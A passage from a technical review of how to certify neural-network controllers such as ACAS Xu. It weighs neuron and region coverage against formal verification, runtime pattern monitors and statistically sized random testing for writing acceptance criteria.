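*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan et al., 2023) provides some of the clearest evidence on what raises these scores. Yuan and colleagues made thousands of copies of 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with slight random noise added, and compared them with the 10,000 ordinary test images. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage that the training data had already reached on ResNet50, a photo classifier. The last column gives the number of top-k patterns, which record the neurons that respond most strongly in each layer.

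| Test set | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | k-multisection coverage (k = 10) | Boundary coverage | Top-k patterns (k = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary images | 2.15% | 8.89% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52% | 40.01% | 1.75% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54% | 40.50% | 4.85% | 100,000 |

Every measure in the table scores the noisy copies at least as high as the ordinary images. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older measures respond more to the number of tests than to their diversity. This fits neuron coverage, which nearly doubles when there are ten times as many copies, but not k-multisection coverage, which hardly changes. The noise itself must raise k-multisection coverage, by pushing neurons into parts of their range that ordinary images don't reach.

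In the last column, which matters most for region coverage, every image produced a new pattern, so the count equals the number of tests. If a network has so many activation regions that nearly every test lands in a new one, region coverage will rank test sets only by size.

Yuan and colleagues also separated unusual inputs from failing ones. Adversarial examples made with the CW attack raised boundary coverage on ResNet50 by 3.94 percentage points. When they applied CW changes to 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers, boundary coverage still rose by 3.33 points. Much of the increase therefore comes from altering the images, so the first figure alone doesn't show that boundary coverage detects faults. The effect depends on the attack, since PGD changes that left the answers the same didn't raise boundary coverage at all.

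*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set of natural inputs may achieve high neuron coverage because it shares the training data's biases. The tests then exercise what the network has learned but miss anything absent from both data sets.

### A newer measure and its reception

Yuan and colleagues argued that a better measure would restore the link between coverage and test quality. They proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), the covariance measure described earlier. On ResNet50, the ordinary images scored 1.03, the 100,000 noisy copies 0.47 and the 10,000 noisy copies 0.05, which is the order Yuan and colleagues consider correct. Adversarial examples also scored higher than ordinary images, and harmless altered images scored lower. When they used NLC to guide how images were mutated, the resulting images triggered errors at a higher rate than those produced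 with the older measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, accept that NLC may be useful for guiding test generation, but argue that it isn't a coverage criterion. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. It ends at 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first, and at 100 if they run last.

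Kim and colleagues measured how much test order affects the score by shuffling the same test sets 20 times. The lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest, so an applicant could improve a score by reordering the tests. Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total.

They also question the order taken to be correct. They compared test sets on 101 mutants, networks given an artificial fault of the kind a developer might introduce by mistake. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test images exposed 44 mutants, and images with harmless adversarial changes exposed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse. Part of the case for NLC depends on that assumption.

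### Coverage and reward in Mountain Car

Controllers have received much less attention. *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) studies two controllers for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Given the car's position and velocity, the controller accelerates left, accelerates right or does nothing. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal, and each attempt lasts at most 200 steps.

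Trujillo and colleagues found that neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.06 with total reward for the first controller and −0.56 for the second. The first controller activated more of its neurons during training, 95% on average against 86%, but reached the goal in only 42% of test attempts, compared with 77% for the second. They conclude that good neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean success at the task.

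This is a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't answer the authority's question. Reward measures how well the controller performs, and a tester looks for attempts where it performs badly. For the second controller, attempts with higher coverage tended to earn less reward, which could even suggest that coverage helps find failures. Trujillo and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to exploration, because trying many actions activates more neurons but wastes time. Exploration happens mainly during training, whereas an acceptance test uses fixed weights.

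*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) nevertheless cites the study among work suggesting that neuron coverage may not help generate tests for controllers that make a series of decisions. That may be true, but a study of two controllers for one toy problem is weak evidence for it.

### Searching for violations in control systems

The most favourable evidence on controllers comes from *FalsifAI* (2023), by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues. Falsification is a search for an input signal that makes a system violate a written specification. The usual method computes a margin that is positive while the system meets the specification and negative when it doesn't, then changes the signal step by step to reduce the margin. The search can get stuck where every small change makes the margin larger, even if a violation exists elsewhere. FalsifAI gives priority to signals that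 increase coverage, which directs the search towards untested behaviour.

Its eight coverage measures take time into account. Some count a neuron as covered if it is strongly active at any moment, some require it to stay active for a set period, and others look for a rise or fall in its output. Such measures suit a controller that runs repeatedly, because two signals can activate the same neurons in different orders or for different lengths of time.

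Zhang and colleagues tested 18 controllers for three systems (adaptive cruise control, engine fuel control and a power converter) against six specifications. FalsifAI clearly outperformed existing falsification tools, but it didn't always beat a version of the search that measured coverage of the input space instead of the neurons. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from spreading the tests out, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

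These results support using coverage to guide the search for violations. They don't show that high coverage makes a search that finds no violations more trustworthy.

### Crash searches on driving and walking controllers

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five tools that search for crashes. The controllers operated the car in Mountain Car, a two-legged robot on rough ground (BipedalWalker) and a car in simulated traffic (CARLA). Each method ran five times on each controller, for 12 hours each time. "Crash" here includes failing to reach the goal in time. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes for random testing and three of the tools and, in brackets, the share of tests that produced one.

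| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| SeqDivFuzz, guided by coverage of states | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz, which looks for varied behaviour | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |

SeqDivFuzz found far fewer crashes than random testing on all three tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on state coverage, which they say has only a limited correlation with crashes. But on BipedalWalker it ran 7,413 tests while random testing ran 444,764, so most of the gap comes from speed. Per test, SeqDivFuzz did better than random testing on Mountain Car and worse on the other two. MDPFuzz provides stronger evidence against coverage guidance. Its original version used a coverage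 estimate to choose tests, but a replication found that simpler rules often worked better. Kang and colleagues therefore used the updated version.

The number of crashes is also a poor measure of the number of faults. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. When they grouped similar trajectories, the 11,945 BipedalWalker crashes from MDPFuzz formed about 13 groups, and the 8,026 from random testing formed about 16. If the two methods were compared by groups instead of crashes, random testing might rank higher.

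They took more care than most researchers to keep the inputs realistic. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained controller completed the same task from the same starting conditions, which showed that the task was possible. This check is conservative because it also discards any real fault that both controllers share.

All of this concerns coverage of states and behaviour. No published study seems to have checked whether, for a fixed number of tests, higher activation coverage finds more of the known faults in a collision avoidance network such as ACAS Xu.

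### When a test is a whole trajectory

The results for image classifiers don't carry over directly to a controller with few inputs. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so an attacker can change a network's activations greatly with changes to the image that nobody would notice. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and changing any of them produces a different encounter, so unrealistic inputs are easier to rule out. A failure in an encounter that is physically possible and within the ODD is a real failure, but a change of advisory between two similar encounters isn't necessarily a fault.

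Coverage is harder to interpret when a test runs over a trajectory, because it accumulates as the test goes on. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists some measures for reinforcement learning that count the neurons active at a single step and others that add up activations over many episodes. With a cumulative measure, a longer test tends to score higher whether or not it finds more faults.

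Test length is often related to failure. In Mountain Car, a failed attempt runs for the full 200 steps, while a successful one ends as soon as the car reaches the goal. In BipedalWalker, a failed attempt ends early because the robot falls over. Cumulative coverage would therefore tend to be higher for failures in Mountain Car and lower for failures in BipedalWalker, even if activation patterns were unrelated to failure. An experimenter has to compare tests over the same number of steps to remove this effect.

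The controller also influences its own test inputs, because each command changes the next state. If engineers retrain a collision avoidance network and rerun the tests from the same 100 starting encounters, the aircraft will follow different paths and the network will receive different inputs. The coverage score therefore depends on the controller as well as the tests.

Finally, the mistake can occur well before the failure. One of the VerticalCAS networks mentioned earlier reversed a climb into a descent, and the near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The activation pattern by then may have been harmless. To study whether unusual patterns predict failures, the experimenter has to find the advisory that made the near collision unavoidable, which usually means rerunning the encounter with different advisories.

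### What would justify a threshold

An applicant might propose accepting a test set once it reaches 90% region coverage. To justify that number, a study would need controllers with known faults. VerticalCAS would be a good starting point because Teuber and colleagues have identified unsafe input regions in six of its networks. An experimenter could draw many test sets and check which ones hit an unsafe region.

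The study should also include seeded faults of several kinds, such as missing training data for one range of speeds, an error in the table of correct scores, or weights rounded too far. Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria by real or artificial faults for much the same reason. Variety matters because full region coverage was informative about only one of the two faults in the small controller.

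Every test set in a comparison should have the same number of encounters and the same total number of steps. Kim and colleagues suggest using a sequence of test sets, each adding to the one before, to check whether a measure responds to better testing. This can detect a measure that doesn't respond at all. But larger sets find more faults anyway, so the method can't show that coverage adds information beyond size.

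The encounters should come from the declared input set, and testers should check that each is physically possible. The comparison should include random testing with the same computing time. Random testing is a strong baseline for a small network because each evaluation is fast.

Even a correlation of 0.76 doesn't show where to set the threshold. For each fault, the study should report how often test sets with coverage above 90% find it, and how often test sets of the same size with coverage below 90% do. If the two rates are about the same, the threshold serves no purpose. If the first rate is much higher but still only 57%, as it was for the small controller at 100% coverage, the authority knows how much other evidence it needs.

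The experimenter then has to repeat the whole experiment on several retrained controllers. Harel-Canada and colleagues had 2,095 test sets but only eight networks, and both of their strong positive results came from the same network. Retraining also changes the number of regions, sometimes by a large factor, so a 90% threshold may be easy to reach on one version and very hard on the next. Even if the threshold worked on all ten of ten independently retrained controllers, the experimenter could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail on at most 26% of controllers trained the same way.

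## Proving regions safe instead of sampling them

A test shows what the controller does at only one input, so engineers use coverage thresholds to try to make up for the inputs they don't test. With a ReLU network, they can often check a requirement for every input in an activation region at once, because the output is an affine function of the input throughout that region.

### One linear program per region

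In the corner triangle of the small controller, the highest command is the solution to this problem:

$$\text{maximize } 10.5x_1 + 10.5x_2 - 18 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.8, \quad x_1 \le 1, \quad x_2 \le 1.$$

This is a linear program, and its maximum is always at a corner of the region. The command is 0.9 at (0.8, 1) and (1, 0.8), and 3 at (1, 1). The linear program therefore finds the fault that five passing tests missed despite 100% region coverage. The programs for the other four regions return at most 0.9, which proves that every unsafe input is in the triangle.

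The same approach works for advisories. Suppose an ACAS Xu network must never output "clear of conflict" in some situation. The network outputs that advisory when it has the lowest of the five scores, a condition expressed by four linear inequalities, one for each other advisory. One linear program per region determines whether any input satisfies all four. Checking that the network always advises a strong right turn takes up to four programs per region, because any of the other four advisories could have a lower score.

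With 39,835 regions, this is an easy calculation. With 20 billion it would be very slow, so most verifiers avoid listing the regions.

### Settling many regions at once

A verifier usually starts by bounding each neuron's weighted sum over the whole input set. If the ODD of the small controller limits both inputs to at most 0.85, the sum for $h_3$ is never above −0.1. The neuron is then inactive for every permitted input, so the verifier can replace its output with zero. The command can't exceed $0.5(0.85) + 0.5(0.85) = 0.85$, which proves the requirement for all four remaining regions without examining each one separately.

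On the full square, the sum for $h_3$ ranges from −3.8 to 0.2, so the neuron could be in either state. The verifier splits the problem into two cases:

- If $h_3$ is inactive, the command is $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$. Neither neuron can output more than 1, so the command is at most 1. This is looser than the true maximum of 0.9, but it is enough to prove all four large regions safe together.
- If $h_3$ is active, the inputs add up to at least 1.8, so both are at least 0.8 and the other two neurons must be active. Every neuron now has a fixed state, and one linear program returns 3.

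This leaves two cases to check instead of five regions. In a network with 300 neurons, splitting on every neuron would produce $2^{300}$ cases, but Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined the state of the rest. Their tool, Reluplex, also delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by allowing a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent during the search. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

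Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete by building networks that encode hard logic puzzles, so some networks will probably still be too hard for any verifier to check.

### ACAS Xu results in 2017 and 2026

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks in 171 separate cases. It proved the property in 130 cases, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 answers took about ten days of computing in total, including 50 hours for one proof.

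One property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Another violation was a real discrepancy with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

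*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the current results from an annual competition for verification tools, including 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools decided all of them, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. The first 45 cases appear to be a single property checked on all 45 networks. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per proof for that property and had failed on four networks. PyRAT, one of the three tools, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network, excluding start-up time. Some of that improvement is due to better hardware.

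Two of the weaker entries help to show where the strength of the best tools comes from:

| Tool | Method | "Property holds" | Violations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRAT, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN | Bounds and splitting | 139 | 47 |
| SuperSimple | Search for violations, then bounds without splitting | 54 | 38 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimization | 115 (not proofs) | 42 |

Bounds alone proved 39% of the true properties, and the rest required splitting. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, much as a tester would. It did well at finding violations but missed five. Its developer acknowledges that its "holds" answers are unsound, and it gave two wrong answers on another benchmark.

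Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main competition returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including one from the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. Two researchers built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input, but checking a proof is much harder unless the tool outputs its steps in a form that another program can verify. Ladner and colleagues make this a long-term goal for the competition. Until tools do this, an authority should probably ask for agreement between two independent tools.

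### Coverage by proof

A verifier that runs out of time may still have decided most of the input set. An applicant can report the shares of the input volume that are proved safe, proved unsafe and undecided.

The small controller shows how bounds produce these shares. If a neuron's sum $z$ ranges from $-a$ to $b$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, its output lies between two straight lines:

$$z \le \text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{b(z + a)}{a + b}.$$

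Applying this to all three neurons gives bounds on the command over the whole square:

$$10.5(x_1 + x_2) - 18 \;\le\; u \;\le\; 0.75(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5.$$

The upper bound is at most 1.5 whenever $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, which proves half of the square safe. The lower bound exceeds 1.5 when $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than about 1.857, which proves 0.26% of the square unsafe. Splitting on $h_3$ then determines which parts of the remaining region are safe and which are unsafe.

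| Evidence | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five passing tests, region coverage 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Bounds without splitting | 50% | 0.26% | 49.74% |
| Bounds after splitting on $h_3$ | 99.74% | 0.26% | 0% |

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) automates this kind of sorting for networks that use polynomials instead of ReLUs. The method repeatedly takes the largest unsettled pieces of the input box, bounds the output from above and below, sets aside the parts that the bounds settle, and splits the rest. It stops when nothing is left or its budget runs out. The method proves each classification but only estimates the volumes it uses to rank the pieces, so an applicant who reports a percentage should state how accurate the volume calculation is.

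Researchers have applied a similar measure to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The estimate must be monotonic in some inputs, meaning that it always changes in the expected direction. For example, it would be dangerous if a higher landing speed produced a shorter estimate. The researchers used mixed integer linear programming, which adds a yes/no variable to a linear program for each neuron that could be in either state. This gave them lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, which they call "non-monotonic space coverage". More computation can narrow the gap between the bounds, and the method also handles discrete inputs.

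If the bounds were 1% and 3%, at least 1% of the space would violate the requirement, at least 97% would satisfy it, and 2% would be undecided. A region coverage of 97% is a much weaker result, because it means only that tests have landed in 97% of the regions, regardless of their size.

Monotonicity is a special case that complete region coverage can prove, because one test per region is enough to compute every slope. If the input set is a box and the slope has the right sign in every region, the network is monotonic over the whole box. The proof requires 100% coverage, a complete list of regions, and slopes computed from the weights.

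Volume also has a weakness as a measure, because it doesn't show how likely inputs are in operation. The unsafe inputs fill only 0.26% of the small controller's square, but they would be far more common in operation if both inputs usually stayed between 0.8 and 1. An applicant can also raise the proved share by adding easy inputs to the input set, such as encounters with very distant aircraft. An authority should therefore check where the undecided inputs are as well as how much of the volume they fill. A known unsafe input still needs a remedy even if 99.74% of the volume is safe.

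### Using a table where the proof fails

One remedy is to use the network only on inputs where it has been proved safe. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid ACAS Xu system in which the networks handle the parts of the input space where a verifier has proved their advisories acceptable, and the original tables handle the rest.

With this approach, the undecided inputs require extra memory. The reduced ACAS Xu table takes up about 2 gigabytes, so if the proof failed for 1% of it, the system would have to store roughly 20 megabytes. That is more than the 2.4 megabytes for the networks, but far less than the full table. A better verifier or a network that is easier to verify would reduce the memory needed further.

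A proof can cover the inputs between grid points, unlike the Safety Net for VerticalCAS, which works only at the grid points. The hybrid design is a sensible use of partial proofs if the original table is still available and gives safe advice. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such table, so its developers would need some other fallback.

### Activation patterns as specifications

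A proof must specify the set of inputs it covers, and for some networks that set is hard to write down. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues proposed using the network's activation patterns to define it. They look for a partial pattern, which fixes the states of some neurons and ignores the others, where every matching input seems to satisfy a given property. A verifier can then check whether every matching input does.

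Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) developed the idea for image classifiers in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. The usual specification requires the classifier to give the same answer for all images very close to a known one. In one of their examples, a test image of a handwritten 1 is 0.53 away from the nearest training image, measured by the largest change in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A misclassified image is only 0.2 away from the same training image, so no safe neighborhood around the training image could include the test image.

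To build a pattern for a digit, they run its training images through the network. The pattern includes a neuron if it is active in at least a chosen share of the images, or inactive in at least that share. They then use Marabou, a verification tool, to check that no input matching the pattern gets the wrong label.

The method works well on the small controller. Over inputs spread evenly across the square, $h_3$ is inactive 99.5% of the time, while the other two neurons are active about half the time. With a required share of 99%, the pattern is "$h_3$ is inactive". A verifier can prove that the command never exceeds 0.9 for inputs that match this pattern, so the proof covers 99.5% of the square.

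Geng and colleagues report that a verifiable pattern covered up to 84% of MNIST test images, while neighborhoods around the training images covered none. The 84% seems to be for the digit 1 alone, because the average over all ten digits at the corresponding setting is 78%.

However, a pattern taken from the network can't replace a requirement. It describes inputs that the network treats alike, which may include situations that call for different commands. Geng and colleagues show an image labelled 7 that matches the verified pattern for 1, and use it as an example of imperfect data. That may be right for a badly written digit, but the proof doesn't show whether the label or the network is wrong. For a controller, the limit on the command still has to come from outside the network.

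### Monitors that flag unfamiliar patterns

Engineers can also watch for unfamiliar activation patterns while the controller is running. In 2019, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka described a monitor that stores the patterns that occurred in training and raises an alarm when a new input produces one that isn't close to any of them.

If the monitor stores the patterns seen in testing and accepts only exact matches, its alarm rate is the missing mass, the probability that an input produces a pattern no test has produced. For the network of width 1,024 discussed earlier, the missing mass was at least 98.8%, so the monitor would raise an alarm on almost every input. Practical monitors therefore check only some of the neurons or allow a few differences.

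On the small controller, a monitor that tolerates differences between patterns can miss every failure. A monitor that stores the patterns of the four large regions flags the entire triangle. It misses no failures, and about 49% of its alarms are false. But the triangle's pattern differs from its neighbor's in only one neuron, so a monitor that tolerates one difference never raises an alarm. Adding the pattern of the passing test at (0.91, 0.91) to the stored patterns has the same effect.

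The MNIST patterns show how false alarms and misses trade off on real data. These totals come from adding up the counts by Geng and colleagues for all ten digits, with 10,000 test images:

| Share of training images that must agree on a neuron | Images that do not match their own digit's pattern | Matches with a wrong digit's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 21.9% | 24 |
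| 95% | 70.8% | 1 |
| 90% | 92.2% | 0 |

The second column approximates the false-alarm rate of a monitor that uses these patterns, and the third gives the number of matches that could lead to a miss. A real monitor would compare each image with the digit the network predicted, so its rates would differ somewhat. Even so, reducing wrong matches from 208 to 24 makes the monitor reject more than a fifth of ordinary images. A collision avoidance system couldn't discard its network's output that often without a very good fallback.

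Checking whether an input is in the declared set is simpler and has no such trade-off, but it flags only inputs outside the declared conditions, so it never flags the corner of the small controller, which lies inside them. A proof can supply a better check. The verifier has shown that the command exceeds 1.5 exactly when the inputs sum to more than about 1.857, so a monitor based on that sum would have no false alarms and no misses.

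### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but computers round numbers. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores 1.8 as about 1.79999995 because 1.8 has no exact binary representation. With this arithmetic, the small controller gives a command of 3.0000005 at (1, 1). A verifier could correctly prove that the exact function never exceeds 3, and the running program could still exceed it.

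The verifier's calculations can also be wrong. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and periodically measures the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and found 16 violations in 50 cases based on adaptive cruise control, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17 violations. At least one case must therefore count as both proved and violated, but no tool received a penalty. This is probably because a new rule gives full points to counterexamples that violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues point out that their reference program for checking counterexamples also rounds, so it can't settle such borderline cases either.

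An applicant can avoid most of this by proving a stricter limit. If the verifier proves that the command never exceeds 1.49 and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes it by less than 0.01, the limit of 1.5 holds on the hardware.

### Requirements that are not linear

Some nonlinear requirements are easy to convert into linear ones. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues verified a Boeing network that predicts the probability of a collision during landing. Its output passes through a sigmoid, which their tool couldn't handle. But the sigmoid always increases, so a probability above 0.75 is equivalent to a sigmoid input above about 1.1, which is a linear condition.

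Checking monotonicity requires comparing two runs of the same network, so the verifier generally has to analyze two copies of it, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues managed such comparisons only for small networks. In 2026, four tools solved all 50 monotonicity questions about the ACAS Xu networks, finding a violation every time. A good collision avoidance system need not be monotonic, so these violations don't mean that the networks are faulty.

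The competition's new specification language can express nonlinear conditions and several networks at once, so the main difficulty is shifting from writing such requirements to solving them. The condition must still be mathematical, so a verifier can't check "avoid unnecessary turns" until someone defines "unnecessary".

### One decision and a whole encounter

The ACAS Xu properties above concern a single advisory. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, the verifier has to follow every possible encounter over time. It starts with a set of aircraft positions, finds every advisory the network could give for that set, and computes where the aircraft could be at the next decision. Then it repeats this with the new set. Because each step may overestimate the set of possible positions, the errors can build up until the proof fails.

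Manzanas Lopez and colleagues completed such proofs for ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. The encounters use only five of the 45 networks, and both aircraft fly at constant speed. In seven of the ten cases, an earlier method proved only 75% of the area safe, while the newer one proved all of it safe. The researchers say the ten cases don't cover all possible encounters. This explains how Bak and Tran could find collisions with the same family of networks.

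The barrier certificates described earlier offer another approach. If the certificate is a ReLU network, it has the form $w \cdot x + b$ in each region. Ren and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the system can never cross the zero level from the safe side if

$$w \cdot f(x) \ge 0$$

at every point on the zero level, where $f(x)$ is the direction in which the system moves. This covers all future time, but since $f$ is usually nonlinear, a linear program is no longer enough.

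The 2026 competition included 12 problems that combine a controller, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate in one network, with up to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding violations in the other six. These results are encouraging for small systems, but they depend on the model of the dynamics. Albool and Shoukry, for example, obtained guarantees for a simplified network model of a simulated running robot, but could check only by experiment whether the model matched the original simulator.

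### Larger networks

Kouvaros and colleagues show how quickly verification can become harder. Each verification query on their landing network, which has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, took less than a second. They also tried to verify an image classifier with about 100,000 neurons on 20 images, with a limit of two hours for each. They proved that pixel changes of up to 0.0001 would not change the classification of any of the images. With changes of up to 0.001, 12 of the 20 cases ran out of time.

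The tools have improved since then, but they still leave cases undecided. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. In a benchmark of 60 deliberately difficult questions about image classifiers, it decided only 38. It also proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

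The number of neurons whose state the bounds can't fix matters more. One benchmark rewrites networks to have more of these neurons while still computing the same function. The two best tools still decided all 120 cases, whereas PyRAT decided 94 and SuperSimple 52. The share of cases left undecided therefore depends partly on how the network is written and which tool the applicant uses, even when the controller behaves identically.

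## Writing the acceptance criterion and reviewing it

Proofs can leave some inputs undecided, and random tests can only put an upper bound on how often a controller fails. An acceptance criterion has to define how both kinds of evidence are used to reach a decision, and a reviewer should be able to check it without guessing what the applicant meant.

### What the evidence is supposed to support

Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to write one for a machine learning component. The argument starts from the safety requirements that the wider system places on the component. Engineers translate these into measurable requirements on the network and support each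 one with tests, a proof or both. They must also justify the combination they chose. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

In an argument like this, a proof or a long run of clean tests can support the claim that the small controller's command stays within 1.5. A coverage score supports at most a secondary claim that the tests were varied enough. Hawkins and colleagues list neuron coverage as one possible kind of test evidence but warn that it is "not strictly analogous" to traditional coverage. They ask instead for coverage of the ways operating conditions can vary, including combinations of them.

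NASA's main study of the subject, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), doesn't supply a pass mark either. Agogino, Brat and colleagues identify evidence that would be relevant to certification but don't specify how much is sufficient at each level of criticality. They also write that it is unclear whether covering the parts of a network amounts to adequate testing. The applicant therefore has to base the numbers on something else, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, or the views of domain experts and users. For ACAS Xu, the lookup table is an obvious existing system to compare with.

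### Three wordings for one controller

For the small controller with the unsafe corner, an applicant might propose "95% neuron coverage" as the criterion. With three neurons, this means activating all of them, which a single test at (0.92, 0.92) does. The criterion doesn't specify the activation threshold or the input set, and it doesn't require the test to pass.

Another proposed criterion might be "every observed activation pattern tested". If "observed" means observed during testing, a single test satisfies the criterion. If it means observed in an earlier simulation, the criterion does not cover any pattern the simulation missed, and the five tests that end with (0.91, 0.91) satisfy it even if the simulation found all five patterns.

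A fuller rule for the same controller could read:

- Input set: both inputs lie between −1 and 1.
- Sampling distribution: the tester draws inputs independently and uniformly from this square, and the applicant explains why operation will resemble it.
- Requirement: the command is at most 1.5 in each of 3,000 tests.
- Missing mass: at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, measured against a list of patterns that the tester froze before drawing the 3,000 inputs.
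- Proof: a verifier has proved at least 99% of the square's area safe.
- Remainder: wherever the verifier found a violation or reached no answer, the system ignores the network and uses a safe fallback command.

As it stands, the controller fails this rule because it has no fallback. The random tests would also expose the fault, since 3,000 of them have only about a 0.05% chance of missing it. If the engineers add a check that switches to a fallback whenever the inputs sum to more than 1.85, the fallback handles 0.28% of the square, and the network's command is at most 1.425 everywhere else. The repaired system can pass, provided the frozen list includes the triangle's pattern, which the network still uses for 0.22% of inputs.

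| Criterion | Least evidence that satisfies it | What a pass permits one to conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% neuron coverage | One test, at (0.92, 0.92) | Each of the three neurons was active at least once |
| Every observed pattern tested | One test, anywhere | The network ran at least once with each pattern on the list |
| The fuller rule | 3,000 clean random tests, a proof and a fallback | The command is safe throughout the proved area, the fallback handles the rest, and at most 0.1% of inputs drawn this way break the limit or use an untested pattern |

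The last entry in the table combines a proof with two statistical limits. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the applicant can claim both together with only 90% confidence. To claim both with 95% confidence, the applicant needs about 3,700 tests instead of 3,000.

The conclusion also depends on the sampling distribution. If both inputs usually stay between 0.8 and 1 in service, the fallback runs 28% of the time instead of 0.28%. The system is still safe, but the operator may find it useless.

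The proof and the fallback are enough to establish that the small controller meets the requirement, so the random tests mainly check that the real program behaves like the network in the proof. The missing mass matters more when a network has too many regions for a verifier to handle. The applicant can then prove the requirement in each region on the frozen list and use the fallback whenever a new pattern appears, so the missing mass is the share of decisions that the fallback makes.

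### From flight hours to a number of tests

Agogino and colleagues recommend setting performance limits so that a component fails less often than its safety target allows. For aircraft, that target is usually a rate per flight hour, but a test of an advisory controller normally checks one decision.

Take a controller with five inputs that issues one advisory per second, like ACAS Xu. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the safety assessment tolerates a wrong advisory in at most one flight hour in 1,000. An hour contains 3,600 decisions, so the applicant can meet this target by keeping the failure probability per decision below

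$$\frac{0.001}{3{,}600} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-7}.$$

With 95% confidence and no failures, the number of independent tests is about 3 divided by this limit, or 10.8 million.

An applicant who forgot to convert the hourly limit to a per-decision limit would divide 3 by 0.001 and run only 3,000 tests. If all of them passed, the failure probability per decision could still be 0.1%, which is an average of 3.6 wrong advisories per hour. The tests would therefore not support the applicant's claim of a wrong advisory in only one hour out of 1,000.

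Dividing by 3,600 is safe even if wrong advisories tend to cluster, because it allows for the worst case, in which each one falls in a different hour. Running time rises quickly as targets get stricter. The times below use the 46 microseconds per advisory that Christensen and colleagues measured for VerticalCAS.

| Flight hours with a wrong advisory | Limit per decision | Clean tests needed | Running time |
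| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10.8 million | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.08 billion | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 108 billion | 8 weeks |
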